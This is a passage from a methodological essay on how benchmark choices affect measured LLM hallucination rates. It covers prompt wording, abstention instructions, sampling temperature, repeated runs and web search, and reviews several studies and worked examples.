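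For a benchmark, the analyst needs to separate choices about how to measure a quantity from choices about which quantity to measure. The two judges in the invented example both measure whether an answer is wrong, but errors per question and errors per missed question are different quantities. Errors per question tells a user how often she will receive a false answer. Errors per missed question tells her how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Carbon's 11% is a rate of the second kind. Short and colleagues give a similar example from psychology, where the share of correct responses measures overall performance and another common score measures how well a person tells signals from noise, after correcting for a tendency to say yes.

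Separating the two quantities changes how the invented table should be read. On errors per missed question, the claim holds in all 4 specifications. On errors per question, with or without partial answers, it holds in only 3 of 8. The total of 7 out of 12 combined a secure claim with a doubtful one. If the analyst decides that rounding is not hallucination and drops the strict judge, the doubtful claim holds in 3 of its remaining 4 specifications.

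It is sometimes unclear whether a multiverse analysis should vary a choice. Counting partial answers as errors could measure hallucination more strictly, or it could measure something broader, such as how often answers are imperfect. For the prompt, the decision depends on the claim being tested. A company that always uses the same cautious prompt in its product has no reason to vary it, but someone who claims that model A hallucinates less in general does.

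A multiverse analysis can make results look more fragile than they are if it mixes different quantities. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 configurations, the effect ranged from negative to stronger than is typical in people, and the paper concludes that a researcher could select defensible configurations to support either answer. But the configurations included nine models and three distances between the anchor and a sensible estimate, so some of the spread is presumably real variation between models and tasks rather than uncertainty about a single effect.

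Pruning can also introduce bias, because an analyst can decide whether two options are equivalent based on which answer helps her case. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

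Short and colleagues suggest that the right approach depends on the purpose. An analyst who wants to know whether published practice gives stable results should include every defensible option, while one who wants to test a single effect should include only equivalent options. A claim that model A hallucinates less than model B is the second case, and each meaning of "hallucinates less" needs a separate result. The wider set makes more sense for finding out how far headlines about hallucination can be trusted, because companies and journalists use the same name for different quantities.

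### Why the survival share is not a probability

The 58% survival share depends on which specifications the analyst includes, so it is not the probability that A hallucinates less than B. Duplicating a judge adds no evidence about the models, but it changes the share. If the analyst adds a second lenient judge that returns the same verdicts as the first, the claim survives 12 of 18 specifications, or 67%. If she adds a copy of the strict judge instead, the claim survives 9 of 18, or 50%.

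Specifications also share data, so their results tend to agree even when there is no real effect. Simonsohn and colleagues tested a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave results in the predicted direction. To see what chance could produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and ran every specification on each shuffled dataset. In 15.6% of the shuffled datasets, the results were at least as one-sided as in the real data (p = 0.156). Only 37 specifications were statistically significant on the real data, and 85% of the shuffled datasets had at least as many.

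They also tested a finding that job applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. The effect was statistically significant in 85 of 90 specifications, far more than chance would explain (p < 0.002).

An evaluator could apply the same test to a benchmark. For each question, she would randomly decide whether to swap the labels "A" and "B" on the two models' answers, and keep that choice in every specification. She would then recompute the survival share. Repeating this thousands of times would show how large a share chance alone tends to produce. This would test whether the models differ at all under these specifications, but it could not show which specifications are right.

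Rohrer and colleagues use the term "illusion of probability" for the habit of treating the most frequent result as the most likely to be correct. They describe an alternative, which is to accept every result that occurs, even once, as a possible answer. Someone who considers all 12 invented specifications justified must then accept that B might hallucinate less. They concede that few researchers find this reading attractive, and it makes sense only if every specification is justified.

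Nearly all specifications can agree and still be wrong. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh developed Prompt Specification Curve Analysis for studies that use language models in place of survey respondents. They varied the model, its persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. This gave 2,592 combinations, of which they used 600 on three questions from a 2024 US election survey. The expected difference between the parties appeared in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications, against a threshold of about 49% from shuffled data. Framing was the most influential choice for the gun control question, and the model was the most influential for the other two.

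Yet on the well-posed questions, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as the gap among real respondents. The direction of the gap was robust, but Crainic and colleagues could tell that its size was wrong only because they had a real survey for comparison. A hallucination benchmark with faulty reference answers could have the same problem, since changing the prompt or the scoring rule would not correct those answers.

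### Pooling results from one dataset

An analyst may prefer a single estimate of the difference to a count of the specifications in which it survives. The usual tool is meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate studies and becomes more precise as studies are added. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method overstates precision when every result comes from the same data. Suppose each of K results has the same standard error, se, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval. If the results differ only by chance, an ordinary meta-analysis gives their average a standard error of se/√K. With 12 specifications and a standard error of 2 points, that is about 0.6 points. The extra precision is false because grading the same answers 12 times adds no new questions or answers.

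Bartoš and colleagues reduce the weight of each result so that the weights add up to one and the dataset counts only once. When the results also differ because of the analysts' choices, they expect the standard error of the average to be

√(se² + v²/K)

where v is the standard deviation that comes from those choices. With se = 2, v = 3 and K = 12, this gives 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 from an ordinary meta-analysis that allows for the same spread. However many specifications the analyst adds, the figure never falls below 2.

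The method assumes that all the results come from exactly the same data. This is nearly true of specifications that differ only in the judge or the scoring rule. A new prompt produces new answers to the same questions, so the data overlap only partly and the interval will be somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The weights need not be equal. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that a team with several estimates could divide its weight among them, and an analyst could likewise divide one weight among near-identical judges. But an average of errors per question and errors per missed question is meaningless under any weighting, so the analyst has to pool each quantity separately.

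## The wording and format of the question prompt

Evaluators can vary several parts of a prompt template, and each of them can change a model's answers.

### What varies in a template

The instructions in a prompt can change how cautiously a model answers. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the same tasks with different framings. Prompts that praised caution reduced confident errors, while prompts that praised competence led to shorter and riskier answers.

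In a multiple-choice test, the order of the options affects the results because some models tend to pick the option in a certain position, such as the first, whatever it contains. Many templates also include sample questions with their answers. These show the model what an answer should look like, but they can also bias it towards a particular answer, for instance if most of the sample answers are "true".

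The template also sets the answer format, such as a single letter, a short phrase or written reasoning followed by a choice. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy when instructed to reason step by step before choosing.

Finally, templates differ in whether they let the model decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has two versions of one template. The plain version requires a single short answer. The other adds an instruction to answer "I don't know" if uncertain and includes that phrase among its sample answers. With the plain version, a model unsure of the heating value of coke still has to give a number.

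An ideal model would give the same answers if the options were reordered or the instruction rephrased, because the task stays the same. Telling the model that it may decline to answer changes the task, so its effects need to be considered separately.

### Prompt multiplicity

Earlier tests of hallucination benchmarks reworded the prompts and found that accuracy stayed about the same. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) looked at the individual answers instead. They ran 16 open models from six families on eight factual multiple-choice benchmarks. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they shuffled the options in 20 ways. For TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they put the six worked examples in 50 orders. For Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used ten automatic paraphrases.

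A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity if two prompts lead the model to different answers on at least one question. Ambiguity, written α, is the share of questions on which this happens:

α = (1/n) × Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

Here n is the number of questions and G(pᵢ(xₖ)) is the option that model G picks for question k under prompt i. The bracket equals 1 if two picks differ and 0 if they match. Because the formula takes the maximum, a question counts even if only one prompt leads to a different pick.

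Self-consistency is a gentler measure for one question. It is the probability that two prompts drawn at random give the same answer:

SC(xₖ) = 1 − Prob[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-agnostic if its self-consistency score is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 prompts lead to option A and two lead to B, the score is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If 17 lead to A and three to B, it is about 0.75. A question can therefore count as prompt-agnostic even if about one prompt in ten leads to a different option.

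The table shows five of the 16 models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts.

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1% ± 0.6 | 48.3% | 28.9% ± 1.2 | 18.5% |
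| Bloom 3B | 28.0% ± 1.4 | 70.1% | 25.6% ± 1.2 | 16.2% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% ± 0.4 | 50.0% | 22.6% ± 0.9 | 23.4% |

On Med-HALT, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 1.5 points for every model, yet ten of the 16 models changed their answer on more than half of the questions. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer on twice as many questions as Llama 3 8B Instruct, although the two have almost the same accuracy.

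Ganesh and colleagues use these measures to separate hallucinations that are consistent across prompts from those that vary with the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. But when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, the same model answered one, two, three or four depending on the prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while Med-HALT had far more inconsistent ones. Models typically scored 25–30% on these two benchmarks, but only 15–20% of answers were both correct and consistent across prompts.

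Consistent and inconsistent errors need different remedies. Rephrasing the question can expose an inconsistent error but not a consistent one. Four common hallucination detection methods distinguished consistent answers from inconsistent ones much more reliably than correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding retrieved documents to the prompt made more answers consistently correct, but it also made some consistent errors inconsistent, because different wordings retrieved different documents.

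The size of these effects may not carry over to current models. The newest models tested were the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, from 2024, and most of the 16 models scored below 30% on Med-HALT, not far above guessing. The evaluators took the option whose text had the highest probability under the model instead of having the model write an answer, which differs from how people use a chatbot. Ambiguity also tends to rise with the number of prompts, so figures from 10, 20 and 50 prompts are not strictly comparable. Part of the contrast between Med-HALT and TruthfulQA may arise because shuffling the options disturbs the prompt more than shuffling the examples does.

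Accuracy also varied between prompts on some of the eight benchmarks. On FEVER, where the model judges whether a claim is true, the prompts differed in their 16 worked examples. Llama 3 8B's accuracy averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Bloom 7.1B's accuracy stayed very close to 50%, with an ambiguity of 0.6%, presumably because it gave nearly every claim the same verdict.

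### Why answers can flip while the average stands still

Suppose a model answers 350 of 1,000 questions correctly under one prompt. Under a second prompt, 150 of those answers become wrong, 148 wrong answers become right, and another 200 change from one wrong option to another. Almost half of the answers have changed, but accuracy has only fallen from 35.0% to 34.8%, because

change in accuracy = (answers gained − answers lost) / n

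Chance alone can explain this balance. If each of the 298 changes between right and wrong is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, accuracy typically moves by √298/1,000, or 1.7 percentage points. With ten times as many questions and the same proportion of changes, it moves by about half a point. A model can therefore guess on many questions and still have a steady average on a large benchmark.

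Changing a prompt can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. When these changes roughly balance, they seldom alter a ranking unless the models are nearly tied. An ordinary confidence interval already allows for them, since it is calculated as if each answer could have come out differently. It does not allow for a prompt that produces many more losses than gains. Such a prompt leaves the ranking unchanged if both models lose equally, but it can change the ranking if one loses more. For example, a template that requires a bare letter could penalise a model that tends to explain its answers and leave its rival unaffected.

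In the table above, Llama 3 8B leads both chat models on Med-HALT by more than 5 points, which is many times the standard deviations. The two chat models are 0.3 points apart, which is about the size of the standard deviations, so a different order of options could easily reverse their ranking. On FEVER, Llama 2 13B Chat leads Llama 3 8B by 7 points, but their accuracies vary by 8 and 12 points. That lead looks precarious, but the standard deviations aren't enough to tell whether it would hold, because the same worked examples might raise or lower both models' accuracies together. An analyst would have to compare the two models prompt by prompt.

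### Why some rankings hold and others change

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, provide the best evidence that model rankings are stable when questions are reworded. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models on them. On average, models' answers varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 lost accuracy and one gained. Yet Kendall's τ between the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

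In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) found much less stability. They varied the instruction, the number of worked examples, and the order, labels and separators of the answer options, which gave more than 6,500 versions of each question. Scores for five small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) moved by more than 10 points, and the models' ranking depended on the format. Greek letters were the best option labels for one model but the third best for another. Adding five worked examples made scores steadier, but they still varied by more than 20 points on several datasets.

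The difference is partly due to the models tested. Average accuracy in the paraphrase study ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. A paraphrase is unlikely to reverse a gap of 60 points, so the order of most pairs was never in doubt. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 still allows about 28 of them to switch order. The five best models were each about one point apart, so their order could have changed even with a high τ. The models in DOVE were closer in size, and so probably in strength.

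The two studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the question and kept the instruction, the options and their order fixed. Each paraphrase was written separately, so there is little reason for the wording to favour the same model across questions, and the flips should be fairly balanced. In DOVE, each format applies to every question. One format always puts the correct option first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would score close to 100%. This may explain the most extreme result, in which one model's accuracy on a single benchmark ranged from 1% to 99%.

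Chance also inflates the range of scores in DOVE, which uses 100 questions per dataset. If 30 of those answers switch between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the score typically moves by 5.5 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of 6,500 such scores will be larger. Chance has less effect on averages over many formats, and in those averages different instructions still moved Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points.

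Hallucination leaderboards fall somewhere between these studies. They test much stronger models than DOVE did, but the comparisons that make headlines are between top models with similar scores. The German benchmark MÖVE, where rankings agreed less closely across prompt versions, is probably a better guide to those comparisons than the paraphrase study.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

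When a prompt is reworded, a model may give the same answer in a form that the grader does not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they graded the answers both with rigid methods, such as comparing strings or taking the most probable option as the model's answer, and with a judge model that compared meanings.

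They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is how many places each model moves. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average ρ between templates was 0.30 for four open models under rigid grading and 0.92 under the judge. The standard deviation of one model's accuracy fell from 28 points to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark whose rigid grader could recognise equivalent expressions, ρ was 0.96 either way. Rigid grading is therefore harmful mainly when the grader is crude.

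The argument is convincing for large swings caused by format. It also casts some doubt on the ambiguity figures from Ganesh and colleagues, who took the most probable option as the model's answer and might have found fewer changes in written answers. It explains less of the DOVE results, because the grader there picked the option closest in meaning to the response. It has little bearing on models that actually choose a different option when the order changes.

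The human check by Hua and colleagues shows that answers do change between templates. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the model was either always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the figure was 88%. These figures may understate how often answers change, since two different wrong answers count as agreement.

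Some rankings remain unstable even with a judge. On GPQA Diamond, ρ rises from 0.15 with rigid grading to 0.90 with a judge, but the second figure adds three stronger commercial models to the original four open ones. For those four alone, ρ with a judge is 0.50, whereas swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of four would only lower ρ to 0.80. On SimpleQA, which most resembles a hallucination test, ρ was 0.81 for all seven models. Hua and colleagues call this high, but ρ would still be 0.89 if three separate pairs of neighbours traded places, so the rankings must usually have differed by more than that.

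### Permission to say "I don't know"

None of these studies tested prompts that invite the model to abstain, although such an invitation matters more for hallucination than for accuracy. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined most of the rest and Gemma seldom declined. A sentence in the prompt that changes how often a model declines can therefore change its hallucination rate even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

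The wording of a prompt can change the measured hallucination rate greatly. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three older OpenAI models hallucinated on 30–50% of items. An instruction to abstain cut the rate to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though the two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. With both at zero, the test no longer showed which hallucinated less.

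The prompt's wording can also reverse a comparison. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent models on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. They used a plain prompt, a prompt that asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and a longer prompt of their own. The longer prompt asked for a confidence score, listed principles of honest communication, and stated a scoring rule of one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for declining. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

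| Prompt | Model | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 52% |
| Plain | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 44.4% | 44% |
| "I don't know" | GPT-5 mini | 29% | 22.0% | 6% |
| "I don't know" | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 32.5% | 23% |
| Points and principles | GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 20% |
| Points and principles | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 23% |

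Among the questions answered, Gemini is wrong less often than GPT-5 mini under the plain and third prompts, but more often under the second. The margins of error on these rates are between 0.8 and 1.3 points, so sampling error does not explain the reversals. As a share of all questions, Gemini gives fewer wrong answers under the plain prompt, and GPT-5 mini gives fewer under the other two.

GPT-5 mini's low rate under the second prompt came with a large drop in correct answers, from about 45% of all questions to 23%, while Gemini's fell from 56% to 48%. The result also depends on how the analyst scores abstentions. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly. By that measure, GPT-5 mini's rate is about 95% under the plain prompt and 8% under the second, and Gemini's is almost 100% and 44%. GPT-5 mini has the lower rate under both prompts, though the plain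 prompt hardly tests this rate because the models almost never decline to answer.

A smaller experiment also found that the effect of a prompt varies by model. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* put 247 obscure questions to nine open models and invited them to leave an answer blank when uncertain. The invitation removed 17% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The gap between these rates was largest for Llama 405B and Qwen 72B, while OpenAI's open models showed no sign of dropping wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

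Because the AA-Omniscience template also encourages models to admit ignorance, Carbon's 11% and Opus 5.5's 50% may partly reflect how strongly each model reacts to that instruction. Zong and colleagues tested small models that are no longer current, so their results cannot show how much the 39-point gap would shrink or grow without the instruction. But they are a good reason to run the benchmark with and without it and report the results separately.

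The wording of an option that lets a model avoid a wrong answer also affects results. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct option in difficult medical cases with one of this kind. GPT-5.2 chose it in over 50% of cases when it read "None of the above", in 25% when it read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". These options are not quite equivalent, since a model that has confidently ruled out every diagnosis has reason to prefer the first. With 400 cases, the gap between 50% and 25% is far too large to be chance. Guo and colleagues also offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". Only four of the 17 models responded as expected, by moving some of their other choices to "I don't know". Several models, including GPT-5.2, instead made more wrong choices on some of the question sets. For GPT-5.2, the shifts were between 2 and 7 points in either direction, small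 enough that chance may account for some of them.

An instruction can also work on one model and fail on another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models to seek help when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The wording used for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and gave Gemma a reworded instruction instead. An evaluator who compares models using identical wording is partly measuring how well each one responds to that wording. Rewording the instruction for each model avoids this, but then the evaluator has to decide how much abstention is enough to stop rewording.

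## Sampling settings, repeated runs and tool access

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the prompt is fixed. Some of this variation is due to chance, and some comes from settings the operator chooses, such as how long the model may reason and whether it may search the web.

### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

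pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model answering the coal-coke question has to choose between "24", with a score of 2, and "28", with a score of 1. It writes "24" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The formula divides by the temperature, so at zero the software instead picks the token with the highest score.

A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which removes occasional right answers on some questions and occasional wrong answers on others. These effects may largely cancel over a whole benchmark. That would fit the results of *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, in which hallucination rates hardly changed with temperature.

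Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to get the same output every time, but this does not guarantee identical outputs from a model hosted by a company. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) tested 20 models on filling gaps in stories at a temperature of 0.8, but ran the judge at zero to make its scores deterministic.

One reason is that computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change a sum. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A hosting company's server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. A different batch size can make the server add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting differences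 are tiny and change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But once one token differs, everything the model writes after it may differ too.

Many large models also contain expert subnetworks, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. When the router's scores for two experts are close, a rounding difference can change which one it selects. In some systems each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so other users' requests can change which expert processes a token. The company running the model may also use several kinds of chip, or change the chips or software without notice.

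Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines can avoid most of this by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, which customers of a hosted model cannot do. Reasoning models are especially affected because they may write thousands of tokens before answering, which creates more opportunities for near-ties. Some also do not let users set the temperature.

### Steady averages, changing answers

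Take a model that has a 70% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of its total is √(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 14.5 questions, so its accuracy will usually be within 3 points of 70%. Now run it twice. On any one question, the chance that one run is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

About 42% of verdicts therefore change when an identical setup is run again (the test-retest disagreement). As with reworded prompts, the average barely moves because the gains and losses, about 210 of each, largely cancel.

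Suppose two models each score 70% on a 1,000-question benchmark. The first has a 70% chance of getting each question right, while the second always gets the same 700 right and the same 300 wrong. The usual confidence interval is ±2.8 points for both. The first model's uncertainty comes entirely from the randomness of its answers, so averaging many runs would remove it. More runs would not help with the second, because its uncertainty comes entirely from which questions were selected. Real models fall somewhere between the two, so the number of repeat runs worth doing varies.

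Jackson and colleagues ran ten repeats on AA-Omniscience. These reasonably support its average score, but they do not show that the individual answers were stable.

The average score can also change between runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software faults. One agent, Codex, running on the model Luna, solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in three identical passes. A rival agent on the same model solved between 66% and 71%, so a comparison based on one pass of each could have favoured either. Switching to a stronger model, Sol, raised the share of cases solved in at least one of three passes by only 2 to 7 points, but it cut the share solved in only some passes from 32–36% to 7–8%. Sol's advantage over Luna was therefore mostly consistency, and scoring only the best of several attempts would largely hide it.

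### Ways to combine repeated runs

An evaluator who runs a benchmark several times has to decide how to combine the results into one score. In an invented example, model A has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B answers the same 65% of questions correctly on every run and gets the rest wrong.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One run | About 70% | 65% |
| Average of five runs | About 70% | 65% |
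| Right in at least three of five | 84% | 65% |
| Right at least once in five | 99.8% | 65% |
| Right in all five | 17% | 65% |

A leads under the first four rules and B leads by 48 points under the last. Both results are correct. Someone who asks a question once is more likely to get a correct answer from A, while someone who automates a task and needs the same correct result every day would do better with B, if B can do the task.

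The average of several runs estimates the same quantity as a single run, but more precisely. Scoring the majority answer instead measures a system that asks the model several times and takes a vote. Voting helps when the model is right more often than not, but a model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly would be right in at least three of five runs only 16% of the time. Voting also doesn't correct systematic errors, and Kim, Gu and colleagues found that several capable models failed systematically, rather than at random, on some school mathematics problems.

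Abstentions make repeated runs harder to score. If five answers to the coke question are 24.8 twice, 28.0 once and "I don't know" twice, no answer has a majority and the evaluator needs a rule for ties. An abstention is also a failure if the criterion is "right every time" but a success if it is "never hallucinated".

"Right every time" is also hard to estimate. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of its chance of succeeding k times in a row is

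C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of c. *AgentWorld* (2026) has the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 1/45, or 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage it 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Over many sets of ten trials the estimates do average 17%, yet each set gives a wildly different figure: 2.2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. An estimate for one task from ten trials is therefore almost worthless, though averaging over many tasks helps. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, object to a related measure, the chance of at least one success in k tries, because it gives unstable rankings when there are few trials. They would instead estimate the underlying success rate and give a range of plausible values for it.

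When some questions are harder than others, raising a model's average success rate to the power k doesn't give its chance of answering the same question correctly k times in a row. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that the true chance, averaged over the questions, is at least as high as this estimate. For example, a model that is always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half has an average success rate of 80%. Its average chance of eight successes in a row is 51%, while raising 80% to the eighth power gives 17%.

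Evaluators can also report accuracy and consistency separately. On Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, accuracy is 62.8% and consistency is 0.61 on one benchmark, and they are 79.5% and 0.84 on another.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind applied the strictest of these rules to easy questions in a benchmark it released on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. An original question qualified only if it was simple for people and at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection makes the error rates higher than they would be on easy questions in general.

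In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the operators sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in several attempts was enough, but they averaged 85.8% under the strict rule.

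| Model | Families passed under the strict rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent and spread evenly across the families, it would pass only about 70% of them (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

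The strict rule widened the gaps among the leaders. Carbon was at most about 2 points behind Astra on single attempts, but 12 points behind on families. With only 136 families, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is roughly 8 points, so Astra's lead over Carbon is unlikely to be luck. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon came second and third on both single attempts and families, so the rule did not change the order at the very top.

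A model can fail a family without contradicting itself, since it may have misread one variant in the same way every time. The score combines repeated runs with changes to the question, so an evaluator interested only in run-to-run variation would have to separate them. The scores also don't measure hallucination in the sense of AA-Omniscience, because 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, and would presumably score much lower if they had to be right 16 times.

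### Answers that change between days

Runs on different days can vary for more reasons than runs made minutes apart. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways.

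Many of the answers were reliable, but Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. More often, chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots can make these errors consistently, in which case repeating the question would not expose them.

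Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 70 answers per question from each chatbot. If a chatbot is wrong one day in twenty, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while 70 tests will almost certainly find it. But the tests won't show whether the answer changed because of random sampling, a model update, or a web search that returned a different page. The facts can also change, as when a government revises a policy. To isolate random sampling, an evaluator would ask the question many times on one day and compare that variation with the variation between days.

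### Web access can reverse a comparison

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming, where sources are rarely available. An automated judge looks up each cited source and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains, for instance, a made-up function.

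To save money, they ran only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three subjects, plus all 200 programming questions. The published rates therefore come from 500 conversations per model. Two models ran both with and without web search:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | Opus 4.5, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 44.8% | 35.6% | 33.0% |
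| Research | 75.3% | 84.0% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 85.6% | 48.8% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 25.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 60.0% | 38.2% | 30.2% |

Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (in its reasoning mode) has an average hallucination rate 6 points lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With search, Claude's average is 8 points lower. Adding search reverses the order in every subject, but in programming it moves GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude.

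Some of these differences may be due to chance. The legal gap with search is 2.6 points, less than its margin of error of about 3.4. That margin is too small, because it treats every claim as independent, and models often repeat a false citation later in the same conversation. If all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the margin on the research gap without search would be about 11 points, more than the gap of 9. With search, Opus's leads of 23 points in research and 20 in medicine would exceed the margin of error even under that extreme assumption.

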